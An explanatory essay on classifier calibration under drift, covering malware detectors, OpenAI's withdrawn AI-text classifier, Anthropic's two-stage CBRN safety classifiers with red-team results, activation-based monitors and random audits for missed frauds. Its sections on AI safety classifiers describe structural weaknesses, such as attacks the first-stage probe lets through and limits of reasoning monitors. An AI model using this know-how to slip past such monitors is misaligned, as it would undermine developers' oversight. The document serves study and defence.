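Malware authors change their programs to escape detection, so a classifier trained on last year's files gets worse at recognising this year's. Security researchers call this concept drift. Transcend, a 2017 method, is designed to catch verdicts that drift has made unreliable by setting aside files that fit poorly with past examples. In *Transcending Transcend* (2020), Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues developed a faster successor, Transcendent, and tested it on files with known dates.

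Both methods borrow their statistics from conformal prediction. The classifier first labels the new file, say as benign. The method then measures how badly the file fits that class. For a classifier that separates the classes with a straight boundary, a file close to the boundary fits badly. Finally, the method compares the new file with past files of the same class:

p-value = past benign files that fit as badly or worse / all past benign files.

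If 20 of 1,000 past benign files fit as badly as the new one or worse, the p-value is 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, the method rejects the verdict and an analyst can examine the file. The p-value measures how unusual the file is for a benign one. It is not a confidence score, so 0.02 does not mean that the file has a 2% chance of being benign.

Each class has its own threshold, which the developer chooses using past files with known labels. Barbero and colleagues looked for the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on accepted verdicts while rejecting fewer than 15% of files. The original Transcend retrains the classifier once for every past file. The team estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Transcendent holds out files in large groups instead, and took 12 to 46 hours.

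Barbero and colleagues used 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained Drebin, a classifier that uses features such as an app's permissions and web addresses, on the 2014 apps and tested it on apps from each of the next 48 months. When no verdicts were rejected, Drebin became worse than random guessing in under a year. The table gives the average F1 over the 48 months for three versions of the method, first using p-values to choose which verdicts to reject and then using the classifier's raw probabilities.

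| Version | No rejection | P-values: accepted | P-values: rejected | Probabilities: accepted | Probabilities: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten groups, pooled | 0.480 | 0.829 | 0.000 | 0.531 | 0.410 |
| One held-out group | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 | 0.388 | 0.426 |
| Ten groups, majority vote | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 | 0.532 | 0.410 |

Raw probabilities hardly separated good verdicts from bad ones. With one held-out group, the rejected verdicts were slightly better than the accepted ones. Probabilities did much better on a set of PDF files that had changed little over time, so a good result on stable data doesn't show that a score will still work when the data drifts.

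It isn't obvious why p-values did so much better. If closeness to the boundary measures bad fit, p-values rank the files in each class by distance from the boundary, and the classifier's probabilities should rank them in much the same order. The improvement may therefore come from where the thresholds fell. An attacker could also exploit this measure of fit, because a malicious file that lands deep in the benign region gets a high p-value and the method accepts the wrong verdict.

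An F1 of zero on the rejected files shows only that the classifier caught none of the malware among them, because F1 ignores benign files that are classified correctly. It therefore doesn't support Barbero and colleagues' conclusion that every rejected verdict would have been wrong. The method rejected about 26 files a day, or 38,600 over the four years, and the whole dataset contains only 26,387 malicious apps. At least 30% of the rejected files must therefore have been benign, and the F1 doesn't show how many of those the classifier got right.

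The paper compares the 26 files a day with an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day. That makes the workload look lighter than it is, because the dataset contains only about 140 apps a day. At the same rate, an app store that receives 10,000 files a day would have to check nearly 2,000.

Recent work still builds on these methods. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) cites both methods as ways to withhold doubtful verdicts under drift, alongside newer ones that also explain what is new about a file. *DRMD* (2025) notes that the same scores can select files for experts to label, so that developers can retrain the classifier. Studies commonly test this retraining in monthly rounds, which gives an attacker weeks between updates. *CITADEL* (2025) objects that most methods for adapting to drift assume a steady supply of labels, but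 there is too much Android malware for anyone to keep labelling it.

Using the classifier's own verdicts as labels saves labeling work but is risky. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, a detector that updates itself this way. Its performance held steady for most of the two-year test but fell in the last four months as it trained on its own wrong verdicts.

### OpenAI's detector of AI-written text

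In January 2023, OpenAI released a free classifier that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Users saw one of five verbal levels, which Fortune (2023) lists as "very unlikely", "unlikely", "unclear if it is", "possibly" and "likely" AI-generated. The Decoder gives the scores behind the levels and the shares of human and AI texts that received the lower four. The shares for the top level come from OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), which reports a detection rate of 26% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. The last two columns are calculated with Bayes' rule.

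| Level | Score | Human texts | AI texts | AI-written, if half of all texts are | AI-written, if 10% of all texts are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 0.1 | 5% | 2% | 29% | 4% |
| Unlikely | 0.1–0.45 | 15% | 10% | 40% | 7% |
| Unclear | 0.45–0.9 | 50% | 34% | 40% | 7% |
| Possibly | 0.9–0.98 | 21% | 28% | 57% | 13% |
| Likely | Above 0.98 | 9% | 26% | 74% | 24% |

The scores were badly overconfident on these texts, and no base rate of AI-written texts would make both the high and low scores correct. Even if half the texts were AI-written, a score above 0.98 would be right only 74% of the time. For such scores to be right 98% of the time, about 94% of all the texts would have to be AI-written, but then 87% of those in the "very unlikely" level would be AI-written too.

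The classifier's verbal labels were more cautious than its numeric scores. "Possibly" fairly describes a 57% chance, and a score of 0.95 would have misled users much more. But "unlikely" and "unclear" covered almost the same mix of texts, so the distinction gave users almost no information. The five levels also ranked texts poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.64.

The tool would have been of little use to a teacher, because if 10% of essays were AI-written, about three quarters of those it marked as "likely" AI-written would be the students' own work. But this estimate relies on results from what OpenAI called a "challenge set", so the classifier may have done better on ordinary writing.

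OpenAI withdrew its classifier for detecting AI-written text on 20 July 2023, less than six months after its release, because of its low accuracy. It had warned from the start that the tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and that people could edit AI-written text to evade it. It had also warned that such classifiers are poorly calibrated on text unlike their training data, and that this one was sometimes extremely confident when wrong. The withdrawal notice gives no figures from the months of public use, so it doesn't show how much of the inaccuracy came from people editing their texts.

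### Safety classifiers at AI laboratories

AI laboratories run classifiers on conversations with their models to block dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Setting a threshold for such a system doesn't require a probability of harm. In most of their tests, the researchers scored WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and set the threshold at the score that only 0.1% of those conversations exceeded. They call this calibrating the classifier, but it only sets how often the classifier flags ordinary conversations and doesn't show whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm.

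The system uses two stages to save computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* traces the idea to a 2001 object detector, in which a cheap first layer dismissed most of the image and left the rest to slower ones. In Anthropic's version, a probe checks every exchange while the model is writing. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, checks the exchange too. The final raw score is

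0.55 × probe's raw score + 0.45 × second classifier's raw score.

If the probe gives 2 and the second classifier gives −3, the result is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. The second classifier can therefore correct a false alarm from the probe, but it never receives an attack that the probe lets through, so the first threshold has to be low. In an earlier two-stage version, the researchers set it to catch the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

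A test of the newer system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Out of every million queries, the probe sent about 55,000 (5.5%) to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 500 (0.05%).

The 0.05% is the share of traffic flagged, not a measured false-alarm rate. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05%. But the flag rate would be the same whether 400 of the 500 flags were real attacks or only five were. A security team that had to investigate each flag would need to know how many were real.

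False-alarm rates also differ greatly between users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's previous system, reports false alarms on 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, but on 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science benchmark. Chemists make up a small share of all users, so a low overall flag rate could hide frequent refusals of their legitimate questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

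Anthropic also paid people to attack each version. The table shows the number of high-risk attacks, meaning those that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost | Traffic flagged | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
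| Two stages | 28 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The saving in cost is clear, but the gain in security is less certain. If the rate of high-risk attacks had stayed the same as for the first system, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Expert attackers outside the paid programme also found attacks on the first two-stage system that worked across most questions, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

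The main results of Cunningham and colleagues do not compare scores with how often harm occurred. A laboratory doesn't need that comparison if it only blocks or allows each exchange, but it would need it to put flags from classifiers for different kinds of harm into a single queue. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier of child sexual abuse images, with a separate section on how to interpret precision in online evaluation. Precision at a single threshold wouldn't show whether the scores are calibrated.

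Some newer monitors read a model's internal activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers have moved towards this work partly because models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which Lindsey argues makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitors. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

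### Finding the misses

Paid attackers know which of their messages are attacks. In ordinary use, an analyst learns whether a message is harmful only by reading it or hearing from a victim. Analysts mostly read flagged messages, so the labels come from a selected sample.

Suppose the classifier from the running example screens 200,000 messages over 20 days. It flags 3,780, of which 1,800 are harmful, and misses 200 of the usual frauds. A new group of senders has also found wording that the classifier scores at 0.1%, and sends 40 frauds a day with it. The classifier misses all 800, for a total of 1,000 misses.

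| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 3,780 | 196,220 |
| Harm score | 48% | 0.1% |
| Harmful messages | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Share that is harmful | 48% | 0.5% |
| Harmful messages found by reading every flag | 1,800 | 0 |
| Harmful messages found by also reading 1,000 others at random | 1,800 | About 5 |

The classifier detects 64% of harmful messages, but if the analysts read only the flagged messages, their records would suggest a rate of 100%, because every harmful message they know about was flagged. They would also measure an ECE of zero, because the scores exactly match the share of harmful messages among those they read. Their records would look the same if the senders had sent ten times as many frauds.

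A random audit of 50 unflagged messages a day fixes this. Over 20 days the analysts read 1,000 of them and find about five frauds, so they estimate the number of misses as

5 / 1,000 × 196,220 = 981.

With five frauds found in the audit, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 320 to 2,290 missed frauds, which puts the detection rate between 44% and 85%. That range is wide, but five finds are enough to show that something is wrong, because without the new senders the audit would have found about one fraud on average, and five or more only 0.4% of the time.

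An analyst who follows the cost rule would never read these messages, because a 0.5% chance of harm is far below the 4.8% threshold. An organisation therefore has to set aside time for the audit, which here adds about a quarter to the analysts' reading. The audit is useful because it shows that the scores are wrong, not because it finds five frauds.

The organisation could audit more of the messages that score just below the threshold, as long as it records each message's chance of selection. Each fraud found then counts as 1 divided by that chance. If the analysts read 500 of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages and 500 of the other 186,220, a fraud from the first group stands for 20 misses and one from the second stands for 372. But the new frauds have very low scores, so the chance that the audit finds none of them rises from about 2% to 12%. If the analysts read only the high-scoring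 group, they would find none of the new ones.

Labelling mistakes can also distort an audit of rare harms. If analysts find five real frauds in a sample of about 1,000 messages but also wrongly mark one in 200 harmless messages as fraud, they add about five false frauds and double the estimate. Having a second person check the ten messages marked as fraud would take little work and remove most of this error, though it wouldn't find frauds that the first reader marked as harmless.

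Late labels cause the opposite error. If victims take a month to report a fraud, nearly all of this week's missed frauds are still labelled harmless, and a developer who refits the scores now will make them too low. Datasets of old files avoid the delay but can leave out the hardest cases. In a test by Barbero and colleagues on Windows programs, a file counted as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus engines had flagged it, so the results don't cover malware that fewer engines recognised.

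A sender can't avoid a random audit by lowering a message's score, but a sender who changes methods quickly may have moved on before the audit finds anything. On a given day, there is only an 18% chance that the 50 audited messages include at least one of the 40 new frauds.
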